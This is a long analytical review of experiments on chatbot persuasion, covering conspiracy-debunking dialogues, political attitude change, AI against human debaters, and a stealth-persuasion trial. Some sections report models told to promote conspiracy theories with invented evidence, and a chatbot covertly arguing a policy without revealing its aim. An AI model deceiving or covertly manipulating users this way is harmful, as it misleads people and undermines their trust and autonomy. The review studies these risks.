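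They recruited Americans online and asked each to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, along with the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered 2,190 people who rated their theory at 50 or above.

The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two three-round conversations with GPT-4 Turbo. For the treatment group, they gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to argue the participant out of the belief. Participants in the control group talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. The conversations took about eight minutes, and participants then rated the same sentence again.

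In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (95% CI from 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The paper's headline figure of about 20% is a relative reduction: ratings fell by 21% and 19% of their starting values in the treatment groups, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. Someone whose rating fell by 20% from 80 would end at 64, still thinking the theory more likely true than false. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group.

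Much of the gap between the dialogues' effect sizes, d = 1.15 and d = 0.79, and the 0.16 for deep canvassing in Miami comes from the standard deviations used to calculate them. Because everyone in the dialogue analysis started at 50 or above, their starting ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15. For ratings that span the whole scale, 28 is more plausible, and dividing by that gives d = 0.60 and d = 0.44. Dividing Miami's ten thermometer points by 28 gives about 0.36. The dialogues' effects are still larger, but they were on judgements about what had happened, whereas the canvassers changed feelings about a group of people.

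The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months. Belief had barely moved since the conversation, with an estimated change of 0.03 points at two months (−2.2 to 2.3). About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up, but if they had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still be 12.7 points. One reason for caution is that some participants may have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier answer. They rated the same sentence again and, unlike the voters in Miami, could easily connect the follow-up with the conversation.

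The dialogues also worked on political beliefs. Among people whose theory concerned fraud in the 2020 presidential election, belief fell by 10.6 points more than in the control group (5.5 to 15.7). Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the difference was 5.8 points (0.3 to 11.4).

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which parts of the dialogue mattered. In the first experiment, 1,290 believers talked to GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the dialogue. One closely repeated the original, and each of the others changed one feature.

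| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Inform only | The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | The model wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| General statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
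| Early rating | Participants rated the theory before giving detailed evidence | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts clearly differed from the original. In an earlier draft of *Just the facts*, the team called that version's effect null, but the current paper reports a reduction of 3.8 points, which is significantly different from zero (1.4 to 6.3). However, this experiment had no control conversation, and in the team's next experiment, people who talked about an unrelated subject also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points. The true effect may therefore be only two or three points.

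The other comparisons produced similar numbers, but each could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points, which is more than half of the original effect. Telling people about the AI's aim might therefore reduce the effect by a few points, or not at all.

Without facts, the model also used far more stories and analogies, so the comparison is partly between facts and stories. Stories seemed to help in deep canvassing, where studies mostly measured attitudes. Evidence appears to matter more for beliefs, as it did in the meta-analysis of health messages.

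The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, included a control group. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%), so most of the persuasion seems to come from the first reply.

People might also have deferred to the AI because they thought a machine would be neutral. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this with 955 participants who held conspiracy beliefs or other poorly supported beliefs. They talked to the same kind of model, presented as either an AI tool or a human expert, and their confidence in the beliefs fell with no significant difference between the two. Costello and colleagues report that people who trust AI change their beliefs more, but in pooled data from three experiments, the dialogues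 still lowered belief by about 11 points among people with low trust.

### Antisemitic theories and breaking news

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested the method on beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories. One group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group talked to it about working from home. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation and by 9.3 points more than the warning.

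The warning helps measure demand effects. People who just read that their belief is dangerous know which answer the researchers prefer, yet the warning seems to have lowered belief by only about four points. The conversation without facts had a similar effect. If social pressure accounts for about four points, the facts account for the other seven to nine. Rabb and colleagues go further and say that demand effects cannot explain their results. But someone who has just lost an argument may feel more pressure to concede than someone who has only read a warning.

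The effect faded more than in the 2024 study. The dialogue group's average rating dropped from 82 to 67 and was back up to 70 about five weeks later. Four fifths of the drop remained, but the control group's ratings had also fallen by then, which narrowed the gap between the groups further. Rabb and colleagues estimate, from how each person's ratings changed, that 49% of the immediate effect remained. The 2024 study used a different calculation, which may explain part of the difference.

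Correcting the belief did not, on average, make people more favourable to Jews (a difference of 1.0 points, interval −0.6 to 2.5). Among the 266 people who started out unfavourable, ratings of Jews rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

A model has fewer facts to draw on when an event has only just happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within two weeks of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). The dialogues lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than an unrelated conversation did, about half the usual effect. With few facts about the Trump gunman available, the model relied more on pointing out how little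 anyone knew.

A third group read a list of the known facts, which lowered belief by only about one point. The tailored dialogue lowered it more, but the list didn't argue against anybody's theory, so we can't tell whether the dialogue did better because it answered people's own reasons or simply because it argued.

The researchers also checked whether the dialogues made people less suspicious of later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people from the dialogue group were less likely to think that the truth would stay hidden. After a shooting at a church in Michigan, the dialogue group was no less suspicious than the others (difference of −0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). The researchers preregistered only the Michigan follow-up.

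### Who has repeated the experiment

The table shows every comparison with a control conversation, first as published and then using a standard deviation of 28.

| Experiment | Relation to the first experiment | Points | Published d | d with SD of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first experiment | – | 16.8 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| 2024, second experiment | Close replication | 12.3 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 2024, less attentive sample | Close replication | 11.0 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
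| *Just the Facts*, second experiment | Close replication, newer model | 13.1 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Antisemitic theories | Variant, new topic and model | 13.1 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Trump shooting | Variant, unfolding event | 7.0 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Kirk assassination | Variant, unfolding event | 7.5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The first estimate is the largest, as expected from the winner's curse, but the effects in the close replications were still between 65% and 78% as large. That is about typical for successful replications of online experiments, and far better than the replications of most of the classic findings.

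However, Costello and Rand co-wrote every study in the table, and the studies all used much the same procedure. Repeating the result with new participants and models makes a chance finding unlikely, but a replication by a team with no stake in the method would be a stronger test.

*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) is an outside analysis of data that Costello's team shared from its public website, where anyone could argue with the chatbot. Of the visitors who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain. These visitors were mostly Democrats and unusually well educated, and some had never believed the theory they typed in. More importantly, the website had no control group, so its results cannot replicate the experiments. The 17% are not good evidence of a backfire effect either, because some people's ratings would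 have gone up without any argument.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

If models persuade mainly through facts, they might be less persuasive when the facts are against them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

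| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Participants also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them. But in the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

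The experiments had no control conversation. Because participants in the first experiment were randomly assigned, the gap of about 26 points between the two groups can be attributed to the conversations. But splitting it into 13.6 up and 12.1 down assumes that ratings would otherwise have stayed the same. If they would have drifted down by one point without any argument, the true effects would be 14.6 and 11.1. The experiments can therefore show that persuasion works in both directions, but not that it works exactly equally well in both.

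These figures also aren't directly comparable with the results for believers, because someone who starts near 50 has room to move either way and little attachment to the theory. It is unknown whether a model could convert firm sceptics as easily.

### Requiring accuracy

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about 60%, from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies dropped from 23% to 6%.

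The researchers attribute the weaker effect largely to the model not following instructions. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote the theory, it didn't, often because it began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The overall average implies that belief rose by nearly eight points in the rest. By that arithmetic, less persuasive arguments explain slightly more than half of the weakening, and the model's failure to follow instructions explains the remainder.

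An eight-point rise from mostly true statements is still substantial. A model can mislead by choosing suggestive facts and omitting context, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time won't catch this.

The fourth experiment compared four newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the theory when told to, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. So developers can build a capable model that resists such instructions, but they don't always do so.

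For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims straight after the final rating. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Conditions for the correction were ideal, because it came within minutes and from the same researchers who had just admitted to the deception. Correcting the claims so soon also means that the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

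Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, willingness to post in its favour rose by only about nine points, a rise that was not quite statistically significant for either model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about the beliefs they report in a survey, although no participant had to post anything.

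## Controlled experiments on AI political persuasion

Evidence can count against a conspiracy theory because the theory is a claim about what happened. Political questions, such as whether Britain should raise a tax or whom Americans should elect, are partly about values, and most campaigns barely change people's views on them. Yet in several large experiments since 2024, talking with a language model for a few minutes shifted political attitudes by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Effects that large, measured minutes later in paid volunteers, resemble older findings that shrank or vanished in replications. The new experiments have far more participants than the old ones, which removes one reason to doubt the results, but several other reasons remain.

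### Nineteen models and 707 issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about a political issue, discussed the issue with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models argued for a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions across 707 issues.

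On average, the conversations moved attitudes by 9.4 points relative to the control group. With the standard deviation of 28 used in earlier sections, that is d = 0.34.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of having a conversation with one. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 with GPT-4.5, so the message had about two thirds of the effect of conversation or slightly more, not far from the 79% in the conspiracy experiment with GPT-5.2. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for conversation, but the study was smaller and may have missed a difference of about three points.

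The main purpose was to find out what makes a model more persuasive:

| What changed | Change in effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, all models | +1.6 |
| The same, only models that developers had prepared for chat | +0.3, not significant |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 |
| Reward model, developers' own chat models | +0.6 |
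| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3, not significant |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the participant's attitude. At each turn, they had the chatbot draft at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's attitude most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about six points to nine, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved.

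The gains the paper reports, up to 51% from further training and 27% from prompting, are relative. The 27% is a rise from 8.3 points to 10.6. Personal information added less than half a point, and the sample was large enough to estimate this effect more precisely (0.2 to 0.6) than the smaller experiments on personalisation could.

The result for model size is less certain than the others. The researchers could assign people to models at random, but GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o differ in more than size. When the researchers gave open models the same chat training, the larger ones were more persuasive. Among the developers' own chat models, which were all trained differently, size made no clear difference.

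The researchers also randomised the model's strategy. A model told to use deep canvassing, by first drawing out the participant's views, was less persuasive than one told only to be as persuasive as it could. This doesn't contradict the doorstep trials, because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to exchange, and the trials in Miami and elsewhere measured attitudes over weeks or months rather than straight after the conversation.

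### More claims, and more false ones

Of the eight strategies, instructing models to use facts was the most persuasive, and models made more checkable claims when they followed that instruction. Across the strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99 because only eight strategies were compared, however many people took part. It is well established that the instruction increased persuasion, but less clear that the number of claims was the reason.

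The instruction to use facts also made some models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the newer GPT-4o, that share fell from 78% with other instructions to 62% with the instruction to use facts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

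False claims may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Telling a large Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether false claims make a model more persuasive.

To estimate how persuasive a model could be under the most favourable conditions, the team selected the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These shifted attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the models' claims in these conversations were inaccurate. Selecting the best performers usually exaggerates their effects, as when a campaign tests five advertisements and runs the one that scored highest. The team avoided this by predicting each conversation's effect from data that excluded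 it.

### Voters in three elections

People may hold weak opinions on many of the 707 policy issues, but most have a firm view of Donald Trump. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates.

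In the United States, candidate preference shifted by about two to four points on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025) report the largest US shift in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, where about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

Lin and colleagues say these effects are larger than those of typical video advertisements. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that 2016 presidential advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or about 1.3 points out of 100. The 3.9-point effect is about three times as large, but it came from six minutes of attention and from voters on the other side, whose ratings could shift further.

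The smaller American shifts fit Kalla and Broockman's view that voters who can rely on party labels are hard to persuade. The larger shifts in Canada and Poland fit it less well, since those voters could also rely on party labels. They may have known the candidates less well, or ratings may be easier to change than votes.

The journal's referees pressed that last point when they reviewed an earlier version, which covered only American votes. One wrote in the *Peer Review File* that a two-point concession from someone entirely on one side is not very meaningful, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. Another noted that the study had not measured real behaviour, such as turnout or donations, and asked for a correction for testing several outcomes.

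The models that argued for Trump also made more false statements than those that argued for Harris. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful.

### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether a person could persuade as well as an AI in the same chat window, which neither project tested. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

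In the first three experiments, British participants discussed one of ten policies in writing with a person or a model, without being told which. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions.

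| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 87 | About 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' paid research, own choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

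The experts could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant (−0.5 to 2.5).

The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To remove this advantage, the researchers also ran a version in which the models' replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. The models' effect fell by 4.2 points, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

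Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of claims it can fit into a conversation. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

Their own figures suggest this can't be the full explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, so they must have made between four and five. The slowed-down models made more than twice as many and were no more persuasive. If 37 claims beat 12 by 4.2 points purely because there were more of them, 12 should have beaten four or five by over three points.

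Each of the debaters' claims was apparently more persuasive, or the delays made the models less persuasive in some other way. Participants enjoyed the slower conversations less, and because the experiment changed length and speed together, it can't separate their effects. It also can't show why making more claims would be more persuasive. Participants might weigh every claim, find the one that matters to them, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last would be the peripheral route in Petty and Cacioppo's model.

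The rules of the chat may have held the humans back too. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and nobody could start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker who could paste from a file of prepared answers would be faster. The canvassers had also learned to persuade by speaking, and deep canvassing was only half as effective by telephone as on the doorstep.

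### Giving away up to a pound

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking, again in writing, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

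Compared with a control conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference was 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). About six more people in every hundred donated after the model's appeal than after the canvassers', and those who donated gave more.

The paper reports that AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The gap of 14.7 pence is well established, but the ratio is not, because it depends on the canvassers' small and uncertain effect. With the same gap, the ratio would be about 11 if the canvassers' true effect were at the low end of its interval and about 2 if it were at the high end.

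A donation is better evidence than a rating, since it costs the donor something. But participants had just received the pound, and they donated it within the same study. Across the 1,528 people who talked to the model, its advantage totaled about £225. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade someone to make a monthly payment from their own bank account, which is what street fundraisers usually want.

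### What was left months later

The attitude changes fade, though not completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the effect in the American election study also lasted more than a month, according to the referees' summary.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their three attitude experiments, a median of ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of the 4,055 answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, participants received another pound after about four and a half months, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

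If the two sets of experiments are comparable, most of the fading happens within the first month. In the original study of conspiracy dialogues, however, there was no measurable fading after two months. One possible reason is that people who learn that a piece of evidence is wrong may never hear it defended again, while anyone who follows the news will soon hear the other side of an argument about taxes.

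### The average of seven studies

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about AI and human persuaders. They combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants, and found a practically zero average difference of g = 0.02 in the AI's favour (−0.05 to 0.09). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size.

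The average is near zero because AI was more persuasive than people in some studies and less persuasive in others. I², which estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76%. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% prediction interval from about −0.2 to 0.3. The AI's lead of 4.6 points over the debaters in 2026, or d = 0.16, is well within that range, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

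The results of the 12 comparisons probably differ because the studies tested different models and formats. Five of them, with 40% of the participants, used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. The average across all 12 shows no clear winner between AI and people, but it could hide improvement from older to newer models, so it is a poor guide to how the next model will compare.

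The meta-analysis doesn't establish that newer models persuade better. Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between types of model. When they also adjusted for topic and format, GPT-3 appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. That analysis fitted five adjustments to 12 results, and they warn that it may be overfitted.

Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), meaning that the results varied with the size of the study. Hölbling and colleagues still consider the risk of publication bias low, because a second method, trim-and-fill, found no missing studies to add. That conclusion is too strong, because twelve results are barely enough for either method and the two disagree, which leaves the risk unknown. Differences in study design could also explain the pattern, since the two smallest comparisons come from Salvi and colleagues' live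 debates with GPT-4, while one of the largest tested short propaganda texts by GPT-3.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, later repeated the meta-analysis with an automated system that searched for studies and combined them without human help. It found an average advantage for AI of g = 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23). I² was 88% and Egger's test was again significant. They call the two results similar because they differ by less than 0.2, but 0.2 is the conventional size of a small effect, and only the new result would lead a reader to conclude that AI is more persuasive. The system also included a study that the first meta-analysis's lead author judged irrelevant. With so few studies and such varied designs, the average depends heavily on which studies are included.

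### Faults that large samples remove

The largest AI experiments mostly avoid the older literature's worst problem, which was small samples combined with selective publication. Croyle and Cooper had ten students per group, whereas the 2026 study had about a thousand conversations for each kind of human persuader. The standard error of the AI's lead over the debaters was about 0.8 points, so a lead of 1.5 points would have been significant, and the observed lead was three times that. Selective publication could therefore hardly have inflated this estimate, even if journals rejected every non-significant result.

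Not every experiment in the field is that large: Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each condition.

The 2026 experiments had many participants, but they covered only ten issues and used 19 canvassers, all from one firm. Persuaders of the same kind differed little from one another, so 19 may be enough to describe that firm's canvassers, but not canvassers in general.

Selective reporting is also less of a worry than it used to be. Lin and colleagues and both of Hackenburg's teams preregistered their experiments, and the 2025 paper marks which analyses were unplanned. The ten-month follow-up was not preregistered, but it used the same questions and statistical models as the original analysis, which left little room for choice.

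Independent replication is the weakest point of the experiments on AI persuasion. David Rand is a senior author of both the 2025 experiments with 19 models and the election study, and he co-wrote the study of conspiracy dialogues. Six of the eight people who wrote the 2026 paper had also worked on the 2025 one. The same fact-based strategy had an effect of roughly 13 points in the 2026 paper, compared with 10.6 in the 2025 one, but the later models were newer, and the country and recruitment platform were largely the same.

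Other groups have confirmed the basic finding. In three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by another team, also found attitude changes, though smaller than those in the largest experiments. No outside team appears to have repeated any of the largest experiments with the same protocol. Outsiders can rerun the 2026 analysis from public data and code, but they can read only 24 of the conversations, because the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, doesn't allow the rest to be shared.

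### Faults that they do not remove

A sample of 77,000 gives a very precise estimate of how people answer a questionnaire right after a chatbot has tried to persuade them, but the estimate includes demand effects.

In the 2025 and 2026 experiments, people rated the same statements before and after the conversation, so they could easily guess its purpose. The election study also told participants that the AI would try to persuade them. The control conversations don't correct for this, because chatting about a neutral subject puts no pressure on people to change their minds about taxes. In the experiment on antisemitic theories, simply warning people that a belief was dangerous lowered that belief by about four points. Nobody has measured the equivalent effect for political issues, but one of similar size would be nearly half the average effect in the 2025 experiments.

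The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more reliable because participants' wish to please should affect both groups about equally and largely cancel out. Both groups heard arguments for the same position, and neither knew whether they came from a machine. The claim that AI is more persuasive than human debaters in a text chat therefore has better support than the claim that AI shifts people's views by 13 points.

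Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a fair argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't show whether the other eleven points were real changes of mind that wore off or polite answers that participants didn't feel bound to repeat ten months later. The Miami canvassing trial was better designed to separate the two, because the voters didn't connect the later surveys with the visit. AI researchers could copy it by having one company run the conversations and another ask about the issue weeks later, among dozens of unrelated questions.

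The human persuaders' results also show how much the setting favours persuasion. Survey participants with no training or preparation moved strangers by 4.7 points (d = 0.17), which matches the effect of experienced canvassers in Miami and is twice that of the later doorstep trials. Untrained people typing in a chat window are probably not as persuasive as canvassers with a tested script. More likely, almost any argument has a large effect when people are paid to read it and give their opinion a minute later. The studies measured different outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the AI's 13-point effect also comes from the setting.

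Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour and had four conversations about politics on average. A screening test first removed people who didn't engage. The participants didn't know of any party or company behind the argument. Outside a survey, people may suspect that there is one, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment with ChatGPT, found that such suspicion makes a model less persuasive.

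Attention probably matters most. Suppose a party invites people to discuss tax policy with a chatbot, and 2% of them stay for 15 minutes. If the conversation moves each of those people by 13 points, the average shift among everyone invited is 0.26 points. If the effect fades as it did in the 2026 study, about 0.04 points remain ten months later. Survey experiments pay participants to stay, so they can measure the 13-point shift but not the share of people who would stay without being paid.

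## AI persuasion outside survey experiments, and what human evidence can predict

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers paid people to engage with an argument, but most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. Joshua Kalla, who ran the deep-canvassing trials with David Broockman, gave people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and had it argue about politics only when the subject came up. Kalla reports in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that the chatbot barely changed their minds.

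### The eight-week trial

Kalla preregistered the trial and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, this chatbot argued against the participant's earlier view without revealing that it was trying to persuade. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

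Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a 0–100 scale with the usual standard deviation of 28, those effects are about 1 and 10 points. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla estimates the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation's effect was almost the same as the 0.34 from the British experiments with 19 models, which were run by a team that didn't include Kalla. It also shows that people could be persuaded on this policy, so participants' stubbornness can't explain why the stealth chatbot had so little effect.

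The stealth estimate is imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size and compared without adjustment, its standard error would be about 0.044, giving a 95% interval from roughly −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for earlier ratings would narrow the interval, and dropouts would widen it. The true effect could be zero or several times the estimate, but even 0.12 is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

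Demand effects probably explain part of the gap between the open and stealth effects, since the stealth group had much less reason to guess which answer anyone wanted. If politeness added four points (0.14 standard deviations) to the open conversation's effect, the real effect would be 0.22 standard deviations, still more than six times the stealth effect. Four points is about the size of the bare warning's effect in the experiment on antisemitic theories.

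### Too few arguments, or weak ones

The stealth chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so its average effect depends both on how many participants heard an argument and on how far the argument moved them. Very different combinations give the same average:

| Share of participants who heard an argument | Effect on each of them (SD) | Compared with the open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.034 | 9% |
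| Half | 0.068 | 19% |
| A quarter | 0.136 | 38% |
| About 9% | 0.36 | 100% |

Stealth persuasion is weak if every participant heard an argument, but if only one in eleven did, it may be as strong as open persuasion, and the chatbot may just have had few chances to use it.

Low exposure is plausible, because a single economic policy is a narrow subject and many people could go eight weeks without mentioning it to a chatbot. Even for elections, estimates of the share of American adults who use AI for information range from 8% to 40% depending on the question, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

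The effects of stealth arguments may also have faded before the final survey, since those arguments could have come at any time, while the open conversation came at the end. In the 2025 British experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If a typical stealth argument came four weeks before the final survey and its effect faded at the same rate, the average would be consistent with about a quarter of participants having had one conversation as persuasive as the open one.

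Secrecy itself is an unlikely explanation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed one of 60 British policies with a chatbot. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent, including its actual instructions, made it less persuasive. In the conspiracy dialogues run by Costello and colleagues, revealing the AI's aim made no detectable difference. Neither result suggests that hiding the aim makes an argument weaker.

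But a chatbot can't argue at length if its persuasion has to go unnoticed. The models that beat expert debaters wrote almost 300 words per reply, and someone who asked how a tariff affects the price of a laptop would notice a 300-word case against tariffs. Secrecy may therefore have weakened the arguments by keeping them short.

Comparing people who mentioned the policy to the stealth chatbot with people who mentioned it to the ordinary one would help to separate the explanations. The two chatbots behave the same way until someone first mentions the policy, so these groups should be alike. Any later difference between them would show how persuasive the arguments were. The logic is the same as for the recycling conversation in Miami. Comparing people who raised the policy with people who didn't would be misleading, because the first group was already more interested in it.

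Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. That conclusion holds for a chatbot that argues only when users raise a relevant subject, whether low exposure or weak arguments limit its influence. It is less secure if a company goes further, since its chatbot could bring up the policy itself, work it into a summary of the day's news, or argue about fifty policies instead of one. Kalla's trial let users choose the subject, so it can't show how much influence a company would gain by taking that choice away.

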